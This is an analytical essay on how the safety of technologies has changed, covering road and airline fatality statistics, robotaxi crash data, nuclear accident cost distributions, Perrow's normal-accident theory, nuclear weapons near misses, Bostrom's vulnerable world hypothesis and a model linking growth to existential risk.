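The US road death rate has kept falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 7,770 deaths for the first quarter of 2026, or 0.99 per 100 million miles, down from 1.05 a year earlier. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that the agency estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of the year, a rate of 1.02. That rate isn't directly comparable with the annual record low of 1.08, because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

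The National Safety Council, a non-profit, includes deaths on private land and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths on public roads within 30 days. The council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) therefore gives a higher estimate for that period, 18,460 deaths. But its *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* shows much the same long-term decline, from 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023.

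### Airline accidents

Flying has also become safer, though its risk was much lower to begin with. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of more than a third in nine years.

In 2025, however, 394 people died on board, up from 244 in 2024 and about twice the five-year average of 198. Two accidents caused 77% of these deaths. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off in June, killing 241 of the people on board, and in January a regional jet collided with a military helicopter in the United States, killing all 64 people on the jet. There were eight fatal accidents in 2025, compared with an average of six. If fatal accidents happen independently at an average of six a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in four. The rise in deaths mostly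 reflects how many people were on the aircraft that crashed, and one such year is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

IATA's death toll also leaves out bystanders, because it covers only people on board. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* describes the year's jet accidents individually. The Air India crash killed 19 people on the ground, and a cargo aircraft that crashed on take-off in November killed 11. Another cargo aircraft ran off a runway and killed two people in a vehicle. Including the helicopter's crew of three, these accidents killed at least 35 people who were not on the airliners.

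IATA can count an event as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million. It hasn't adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so its count now includes milder accidents than it did then, and this understates the long-term improvement.

### Four generations of jet

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations by their technology and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. Its last figures for the first and second generations date from about the early 1980s and the late 2000s, respectively. Those for the third and fourth cover 2016 to 2025.

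| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Jet engines, dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight-envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

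Loss of control in flight caused more fatal accidents over the past 20 years than anything else. Fourth-generation aircraft, whose computers do the most to limit what pilots can command, have had a 91% lower rate of these accidents than third-generation aircraft since 1958, and Airbus counted none for the fourth generation in the last decade. This counts against the simple claim that more automation always means less control.

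Airbus has an interest in the result it reports, since its own aircraft made 79% of all fourth-generation flights in 2025. It classifies aircraft by technology rather than age, so the Boeing 737 MAX, the main rival to its best-selling A320 family, counts as third-generation even though it entered service in 2017. The deaths in the two MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are therefore not counted in the fourth generation.

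The comparison may also partly reflect who flies the aircraft. Poorer airlines and cargo carriers tend to fly older types and may have weaker training and maintenance. If that explained the whole difference, third-generation aircraft should also fly into the ground more often than fourth-generation ones, since both have terrain warnings. Airbus's figures for the last decade show 0.01 fatal accidents of this kind per million flights for the third generation and zero for the fourth. The gap was much wider for loss of control, at 0.06 against zero. These rates rest on a handful of crashes, but they are consistent with the view that envelope protection itself prevented some accidents.

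Airbus left the Air India crash out of its statistics because investigators had not yet established a cause. The plane was a 787, a fourth-generation aircraft. Aircraft of that generation made well over 100 million flights in the ten-year period, so including the crash would raise their rate by less than 0.01 accidents per million flights. But the crash killed 260 people, about three times as many as all the fatal accidents Airbus did count for 2025 combined. The accident rate doesn't reflect this because it counts each crash once, however many people die.

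### What lowered the rates

Airlines learned to prevent accidents by investigating earlier ones. After two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Metal fatigue had started at the corners of openings in the cabin wall, and designers everywhere then knew to look for it.

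An international agreement, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, now requires countries to investigate accidents and publish what they learn. But for accidents between 2019 and 2023, IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports as required. The figure was 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate of any region. This doesn't show that missing reports cause crashes, because poor countries may struggle with both aviation safety and accident investigation.

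Airlines also learned from flights that landed safely. In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential national system through which pilots could report their own mistakes to an agency with no power to punish them.

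Terrain warnings alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Together with better navigation displays, they helped make such fatal accidents 87% rarer in the third generation of jet airliners than in the second, by Airbus's count.

On the roads, by contrast, much of the gain came from making crashes survivable. Seat belts hold people in place, crumple zones lengthen the time over which the car stops, and collapsible steering columns keep the driver from being impaled. Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies saved over 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Better emergency care after crashes also contributed to the falling death rate.

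Road builders made fast roads safer by removing whole types of crash. A motorway has no junctions, no oncoming traffic and, normally, no pedestrians. In 2025 about 4,600 people died on America's interstate highways, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). Interstates are the country's fastest roads and carry about a quarter of all traffic, but they accounted for only 13% of deaths, so a mile on them was less than half as deadly as a mile on other roads.

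Laws changed who drives and in what condition. American states now usually allow young drivers to drive at night and carry passengers in stages. Crashes involving drunk drivers caused nearly half of all road deaths in 1982 and about 30% in 2024. Airline pilots face much stricter rules and must pass regular skills tests, whereas most motorists pass one test in their lives.

Automatic protection came last. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, and the US regulator, NHTSA, has required it on all new cars since the 2012 model year. In 2026 NHTSA delayed its deadline for requiring automatic emergency braking by two years. According to Potter, the agency estimated that the braking rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully phased in.

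People had to choose these measures, often after a disaster, and then pay for them or pass laws that made manufacturers pay. The measures did not follow automatically from better engines or faster cars.

### Speed and the designs that disappeared

Airbus's figures show that airliners became safer as they became more capable, but they are little evidence about the effect of speed, because airliners stopped getting faster. The big increase in speed came when jets replaced propeller airliners, which flew at about 500 km/h. A Boeing 707 of the early 1960s cruised at about 900 km/h. A modern Boeing 787 cruises at about the same speed, and an Airbus A320 is slightly slower. Manufacturers have since improved range, fuel use and automation, but have kept cruising speeds just below the speed of sound, where drag and fuel consumption start to rise steeply.

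Concorde was the exception, because its speed did create a hazard, though on the runway rather than in supersonic flight. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. In July 2000 one of its tyres ran over a strip of metal on a Paris runway and burst, and the debris ruptured a fuel tank. The crash killed 113 people. Concorde's slender wings meant it had to take off faster than other airliners, and the higher speed put more strain on its tyres. French investigators found that these had failed far more often per flight than those of ordinary airliners.

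Concorde had one fatal crash in fewer than 100,000 flights, a rate of more than ten per million flights and several times that of any generation in Airbus's table. One crash is too few to estimate a rate, and the day before it the rate was zero. Airbus's *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* puts Concorde in the second generation, where its few thousand flights a year were far outnumbered by those of the Boeing 727 and the DC-9.

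Airlines withdrew Concorde mainly because it lost money, but they have dropped other designs because they were dangerous. The original Comet never returned to normal passenger service after its crashes, and passenger travel by hydrogen airship ended after the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937. Accident rates cover only the machines people still use, so they fall partly because people stop using the most dangerous ones. This is possible when a society can withdraw a bad design after a few crashes. Safety could not improve this way for a technology that people could not withdraw, or whose first failure was irreversible.

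Roads provide a better test of whether speed makes travel more dangerous. The Ford Model T, the most common American car of the early 1920s, had a top speed of about 70 km/h. Traffic on open interstates now averages around 110 km/h. Most of this increase came before the 1970s, over decades when the death rate per mile fell by about 80%. This contradicts the simple form of the claim that technology becomes more dangerous as it advances.

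Speed still caused deaths as driving became safer. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 miles per hour (89 km/h) in January 1974, during the oil crisis. FHWA's table shows that deaths fell 16% that year, while miles driven fell only 2.5%. The fuel shortage also changed where and when people drove, so the limit doesn't explain the whole drop in deaths. Congress repealed the limit in 1995, and Charles Farmer of IIHS later estimated that higher state speed limits had caused nearly 37,000 deaths between 1993 and 2017. Other improvements outweighed the effect of speed, but the roads would have been even safer if traffic had also been slower.

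Over the past century as a whole, therefore, cars and airliners did not become more dangerous per use as they advanced. However, speed still adds danger that something else must offset.

### People outside the car

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, and whether car occupants in the United States gained at pedestrians' expense depends on the period. From 1975 to 2025, pedestrian deaths per vehicle mile fell by about 65% and other road deaths per vehicle mile by about 68%, so the two groups gained almost equally. But the yearly number of pedestrian deaths fell from about 7,500 in 1975 to a low of 4,109 in 2009 and then rose. NHTSA puts it at 7,080 in 2024 and 6,529 in 2025.

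Pedestrian deaths per vehicle mile rose by about 40% between 2009 and 2025, while all other road deaths per vehicle mile fell by about 10%. Pedestrians now make up 18% of road deaths, up from 12% in 2009. Pedestrian deaths had fallen before then, but partly because Americans were walking less. The share who walked to work halved between 1980 and about 2010.

Larger vehicles are one suspected cause of the recent rise in pedestrian deaths. In 2023, IIHS researchers who studied nearly 18,000 pedestrian crashes found that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches (about a metre) high were about 45% more likely to kill the person they hit than low cars with sloping fronts. A heavier, taller vehicle protects its occupants better in many collisions, so people who buy one make themselves safer and others less safe. Vehicle size can't be the whole explanation, since much of the increase happened after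 dark on wide urban roads.

From 2013 to 2022, the pedestrian death rate rose by half in the United States and fell by about a quarter in the typical country among 27 other rich ones, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Drivers in all of these countries had access to much the same technology, so the US rise was not inevitable.

Pedestrian deaths fell by 8% in 2025, and deaths of people in cars fell by 10%. Cyclist deaths rose by 4%, to 1,148. NHTSA has counted riders of motorised bicycles as cyclists since 2022, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary cycling became more dangerous.

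### Whether drivers use up their safety

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity feel safer. If drivers compensated fully, for example by driving faster, safety measures would not make roads any safer. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had compensated almost fully for the devices that US law had required in new cars since the mid-1960s, including seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices.

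Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to model the death rate from income, alcohol consumption, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then projected what the rate would have been up to 1972 without the safety rules. The actual rate was about the same, so he concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the rules' benefit. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers took less care.

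FHWA's table reproduces the core of this result without any model. Between 1947 and 1965 the death rate fell by an average of about 2.5% a year. Extending that trend to 1972 gives a rate of 4.43, close to the actual figure of 4.41. But the rate had been rising before the rules took effect, from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. Peltzman's conclusion holds only if the rate would have started to fall again without the rules, for the reasons in his model. If it would have stayed at 5.50, the rules may have saved thousands of lives a year. Seven years of national totals aren't enough to determine what would have happened without the rules.

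A taxi company in Munich made a more direct test possible by fitting only some of its cars with antilock brakes. The drivers did not choose which cars they drove. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl reported that the cars with antilock brakes had slightly more than their share, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Hidden sensors in 20 of the cars recorded more very hard braking in those with antilock brakes. Observers also posed as passengers without knowing which kind of car they were in. They found that drivers with antilock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

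The drivers had apparently responded to better brakes by driving faster. In the fourth year the company got drivers to be more careful by making them pay part of the repair costs and threatening to dismiss those with bad records. Accidents fell sharply in both groups.

In later studies, the offset ranged from nearly complete to negligible, depending on the device. Kahane and Jennifer Dang of NHTSA found in 2009 that antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes in the United States, because collisions with pedestrians and other cars fell but more cars ran off the road. Cars with the system still had 6% fewer crashes overall. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws, which states had introduced at different times, and found that higher belt use reduced total deaths. They found no significant sign that belted drivers endangered other people, though belts saved fewer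 lives than the government had assumed.

It makes sense that drivers would compensate for better brakes by taking more risk, but not for a collapsible steering column, because they feel the brakes every time they use them and don't notice the column. James Hedlund, a former NHTSA official, argued in 2000 that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk and they are free to do so. A taxi driver with antilock brakes and a fare to earn meets all four conditions.

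Even if more reckless driving cancelled the benefit of safer cars in Peltzman's period, it has not done so in the half-century since. Deaths per mile have fallen by 75% since 1972. Drunk-driving laws and better hospitals account for some of that, but car occupants also die less often in crashes of the same severity.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car has no driver who might compensate. The most crash data on these cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off.

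To get these figures, Waymo divides its crashes by its driverless miles and compares the result with human crash rates on surface streets (ordinary roads rather than motorways) in the areas where it operates. It counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever caused it. This avoids arguments about blame, but it raises Waymo's crash rate even when a human driver runs into a stationary robotaxi.

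Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about 3. With so few Waymo crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. The airbag comparison is statistically firmer because it rests on more crashes, roughly 78 against an expected 435.

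People outside the cars appear to benefit as well. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, for a paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. If this holds up, driverless cars would differ from tall, heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside partly at the expense of those outside.

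Most of the evidence comes from Waymo itself, although outsiders have some ways to check it. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's research has been peer-reviewed and that the company reports crashes to federal authorities. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25 million miles. The study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent models with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are a useful second measure because they don't depend on anyone reporting a crash to the police, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

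The human benchmark for robotaxis is an average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or speeding. A robotaxi that obeys the speed limit and never drives drunk would be safer than that average even if it drove no better than a careful person. This hardly matters for public health, since robotaxis would replace average drivers, but it matters a good deal to a careful driver deciding whether to use one.

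Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, as Quartz points out, so the results may not apply to country roads or snow. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. For example, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing.

As with airliners, the statistics cover only the machines that remained in use. Uber ended its driverless programme after a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo's record is good evidence about Waymo's cars in the places where they drive, but not about driverless cars in general. The record is also still too short to compare deaths, since human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 271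 million miles at the national rate.

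## How accidents can become rarer and larger at once

Suppose technology A causes ten accidents a year, and each kills one person. Technology B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise harms nobody. B kills 1,000 people a year on average, 100 times as many as A, but it has a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of going 50 years without an accident. If it does, A will have killed about 500 people by then, and most observers will think A is more dangerous.

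We can judge the safety of cars and airliners by their accident rates because there are many crashes to count and no single crash adds much to the total. For technology B, even 50 years without an accident is weak evidence of safety.

The same technology can also move from frequent small accidents to rare large ones. Suppose engineers connect A's machines into a network, so that each can take over when another fails. Accidents become a thousand times rarer, falling from ten a year to one a century, but each one now brings down the whole network and kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths rise from 10 a year to 100. Flood defences can have a similar effect. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it. A flood high enough to overtop it then destroys more than it would have before the levee was built.

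### Heavy tails

How much the rare accidents matter depends on how quickly probability falls as size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls so slowly that a few huge losses can make up most of the total. The usual example is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

Here X is the loss from one accident, u is the smallest loss the model covers, and α sets how fast the probability falls as losses grow. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times rarer, so they add less to the total than the smaller ones do. If α is 0.5, losses ten times as large are only about three times rarer, so they add about three times as much to the total.

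When α is 1 or less, this continues at every scale and the average loss is mathematically infinite. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but the average then depends mostly on that limit, and we can't estimate that limit from past accidents if none of them came near it. Until a very large accident happens, the average of past losses will usually be below the true average.

### The nuclear record

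In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette looked for this pattern in nuclear energy. They searched published sources, from journals to newspapers, and found 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage. They measured the harm of each in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for each death. According to their companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, their dataset had more than three times as many accidents as studies that relied on the official seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale.

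The fitted rate of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million fell from about 0.016 per reactor per year in 1970 to between 0.002 and 0.003 by 2014, when it amounted to roughly one accident a year worldwide. The rate dropped after Chernobyl in 1986 and has been roughly flat since.

The median cost of accidents above the $20 million threshold also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with α at about 0.55. The three costliest accidents on the list, at Fukushima (2011), Chernobyl and Tsuruga in Japan (1995), happened after 1980, and the next seven happened before it. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

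The "dragon-kings" of the title are accidents too large even for the heavy-tailed curve that fits the others. The accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union, each released over a hundred times more radiation than the largest of the other accidents. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that beyond some threshold, failures set off further failures and the accident becomes uncontrollable. If so, operators lose control of a reactor at a fairly definite point, even if they can't tell where it is.

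The evidence for a separate class of runaway accidents is suggestive at best. The result for radiation, based on 15 events, is just significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.04), and the result for costs is not (p of about 0.1). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest accidents are dragon-kings, though it notes that the shape of the data weakens the tests. Radiation is also a poor guide to harm. Three Mile Island scores almost as high as Chernobyl on the radiation scale, but most of what escaped was gas that dispersed, and it cost a small fraction as much.

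The cost estimates changed a lot between the preprint and the published version (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017). *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) lists the revised costs.

| | 2015 preprint | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion |
| Cost of Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion |
| Cost of Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $11 billion |
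| Time within which a Fukushima-sized accident has a 50% chance | 50 years | 60–150 years |
| Time within which an accident the size of Three Mile Island has a 50% chance | 10 years | 10–20 years |

A critic writing for the Russian political party Yabloko had objected to the preprint's figure for Chernobyl and put the cost at $500 billion or more, based on official Ukrainian, Belarusian and Russian estimates. The revised figure is closer to his. The revision also strengthened the main finding, since Chernobyl and Fukushima are now estimated to have cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents together. The estimated waiting times are much less certain. The preprint warns of "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and the published version doesn't account for any safety improvements since Fukushima.

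Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the median. The industry probably reported more of its small accidents after Three Mile Island in 1979, and that alone would lower the median. The data also do not show that suppressing moderate accidents *caused* the large ones. Some nuclear experts reject this kind of statistical analysis altogether, because every reactor is different and the industry fixes the faults that each accident reveals. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers learn from accidents too.

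The industry usually assesses risk by listing the ways a plant could fail, estimating the probability of each and adding up the probabilities. The official American assessment of 1975 predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, according to the essay *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*. The accident at Three Mile Island came after about 500. If the prediction had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been about 2.5%. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), an earlier paper that Sornette co-wrote, also found that such assessments largely underestimate losses.

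Specialists defend the method by pointing out that most assessments cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. But Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, attribute 95% of the risk to factors outside the system, such as the tsunami that flooded Fukushima. They calculate that designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents of that size to about one every 300 years across all the world's reactors.

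This doesn't show that nuclear power is more dangerous than the alternatives. Wheatley and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that fine-particle air pollution, much of it from coal, kills 7 million people a year. A country that replaces reactors with coal plants avoids a small chance of a very large accident, but pollution from the coal plants kills people every year.

### Perrow and Three Mile Island

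In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both complex interaction and *tight coupling* will have serious accidents however well people run them. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly causes the next, with little slack between them. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers know what to watch. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department can go uncorrected for months without bringing down the rest.

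His main example was Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves shut, and a paper tag hid one of the warning lights. Within seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down. This was how the designers intended the plant to respond, but the relief valve then stuck open.

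A light on the control panel went out when the valve lost the electrical signal that held it open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It was still open, and cooling water escaped for over two hours. Meanwhile, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank on the cooling circuit, so the instruments showed plenty of water. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Like Wiener's patient who can move his legs but can't feel where they are, the operators had working controls but misleading information.

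Perrow argued that each of these failures was ordinary and had a backup, but that nobody had planned for the combination. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can fail or mislead operators. He also thought that such plants need two incompatible kinds of management. People on the spot need the freedom to work out what is happening because the plants are complex, but tight coupling also requires everyone to follow strict central rules immediately.

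He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he judged the possible catastrophe too large for the benefits. He would have kept airliners and chemical plants and made them safer. His recommendations thus depended on how much harm an accident could do at worst, as well as on how likely accidents were.

### High-reliability organisations and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Aircraft carriers were the most striking example. Serious accidents were rare even though crews launched and landed jets on a short, crowded, moving deck, many sailors were about 20 years old, and much of the crew changed every year.

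The Berkeley researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and leaders who put safety ahead of output. They also found that the crew followed the normal ranks in quiet periods, but that even the most junior sailor could halt a landing during flight operations. In a story often retold in this research, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and his commanders praised him the next day. Switching between central and local control as the work required is a direct answer to Perrow's management dilemma.

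The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley view. The military had money, discipline, many layers of backup and strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and none had happened. But he found records of many near misses in the archives.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm also went off at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for interceptors armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills at that level of alert, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the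 runway.

Sagan also describes a backup that created a new danger. The United States kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion would have silenced both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked exactly like an attack.

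Sagan had expected the evidence to favour the Berkeley researchers, but he concluded that it fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the military had often failed to learn from near misses, because people who had made mistakes had reasons to hide them. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed such organisations could prevent every accident, only that some did far better than Perrow's theory implied. Both sides can cite the same history, because the backups and alert officers did prevent a disaster each time, but a run of near misses is also what one would see before a disaster.

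Perrow's theory has a weakness, which is that it is hard to test. If a complex, tightly coupled system has no serious accident, the theory's defenders can always say that it hasn't run for long enough. Perrow also gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is tempting to decide that a system had too much of both after it has failed. Falling accident rates don't refute him either, because he claimed that such accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent. Fatal airliner accidents, for example, have become much rarer, even though he counted aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. Because the theory is compatible with any accident rate, it is of little help to someone deciding whether to build another plant.

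The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the theory doesn't even fit Three Mile Island very well. Eighteen months before the accident, the same type of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that the same error could uncover a core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. On this account, people could have prevented the accident by passing on a known lesson, as with the TWA crash after United's near miss.

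Perrow's description of how such accidents unfold is more useful than his claim that they are inevitable, because engineers can act on it. They can add slack, separate systems that don't need to be connected, and install instruments that show whether a valve is actually open.

### Who bears the harm

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that unsafe technology rarely does lasting damage if it mainly harms its users. If the risk of flying outweighed the benefit, people would stop flying. If they keep flying, they are better off on average, even though some of them die. For an unsafe technology to make the world much worse, its accidents have to harm mainly people other than its users, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory.

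Garfinkel is fairly optimistic even about bystander harm. He expects engineers to solve safety problems over time, because people are less willing to use a technology the more unsafe it is, and everyone has some reason to fix it. This won't happen if an early accident is so bad that nobody is left to fix the problem. He worries more about technologies that harm outsiders even when they work perfectly, because their makers have no fault to fix.

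The first step of this argument assumes that users know the risk. That is reasonable for cars, but the users of technology B would have seen no accidents in 50 years and might think it is safe. The step also assumes that whoever profits from the technology pays for its failures. But as Wheatley and colleagues point out, taxpayers or society at large usually bear the cost of a major nuclear accident, rather than the operators.

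Competition can also outweigh the incentive to be safe. American planners knew that bombers carrying nuclear weapons would sometimes crash, but accepted this because they feared a surprise attack more. Denmark, which governs Greenland, had good reason to object to the flights, but it had no safer bomber to offer, and its policy against nuclear weapons on its territory did not keep them out. Organisations also cause many accidents by neglecting maintenance or punishing people who report bad news, and engineers can't fix those problems by themselves.

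Garfinkel accepts that competition can have this effect but thinks it requires an unusual combination of conditions. The technology must offer each user a large benefit at small personal risk, pose a large risk to outsiders, and become safer only slowly. He regards weapons of mass destruction as a special case, because they can protect a country from invasion and are meant to harm outsiders. Even with nuclear weapons, the United States ended its airborne alert soon after the Thule crash and came to rely on missiles and submarines. The disagreement is therefore about how many other technologies meet these conditions. An AI system that gave one country a decisive military advantage might meet them, but one that helps people write letters would not.

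### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because nobody knows how to uninvent something.

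Nuclear weapons turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one in a million of the world's 8 billion people wanted to destroy a city, that would be 8,000 people. They could do it without any accident or malfunction, even if nearly everyone else refused to.

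The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing serious harm, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. The dangers include easily made bombs, weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, technologies whose small individual harms add up, and experiments that accidentally destroy everything.

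The conclusion depends on the urn containing a black ball and on people continuing to draw. Bostrom argues that it's plausible the urn contains one, but doesn't claim to know. The fact that nobody has drawn a black ball so far is weak evidence that there isn't one, for the same reason that a clean record is weak evidence about technology B. It also doesn't support the claim that there is one.

The urn metaphor also leaves out how one invention can change the danger of another. A new vaccine can make an existing virus less dangerous, for example, so the order in which people invent things matters. Bostrom makes a related point when he recommends that societies speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

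Bostrom's more drastic remedies have drawn the most criticism. A state would need to watch everyone nearly all the time to stop every small group from using an easily made weapon, and stopping rival states might take something close to a world government. Either could itself become a catastrophe if the wrong people controlled it. Bostrom acknowledges this and presents his argument as a reason to weigh that danger against the danger from the weapons, not as a plan.

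### Growth and existential risk

Bostrom's urn suggests that slower invention would be safer. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that it often would not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with the possibility that danger comes from technologies that already exist. Each level of technology A then carries some yearly risk δ(A) of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The chance of surviving indefinitely is

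S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

X is the total risk added up over all future levels of technology, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The speed is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.1%. The chance of disaster is about 9.5% if that takes 100 years and about 4.9% if it takes 50. Stopping in the middle would be the worst choice, since disaster becomes nearly certain if even a 0.1% yearly risk never ends.

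This works only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption in return for safety. In their model, new technology always raises the risk if the planner does nothing. While people are poor, an extra unit of consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner adopts risky technologies. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls with wealth a Kuznets curve, a name first used for similar claims about inequality and pollution.

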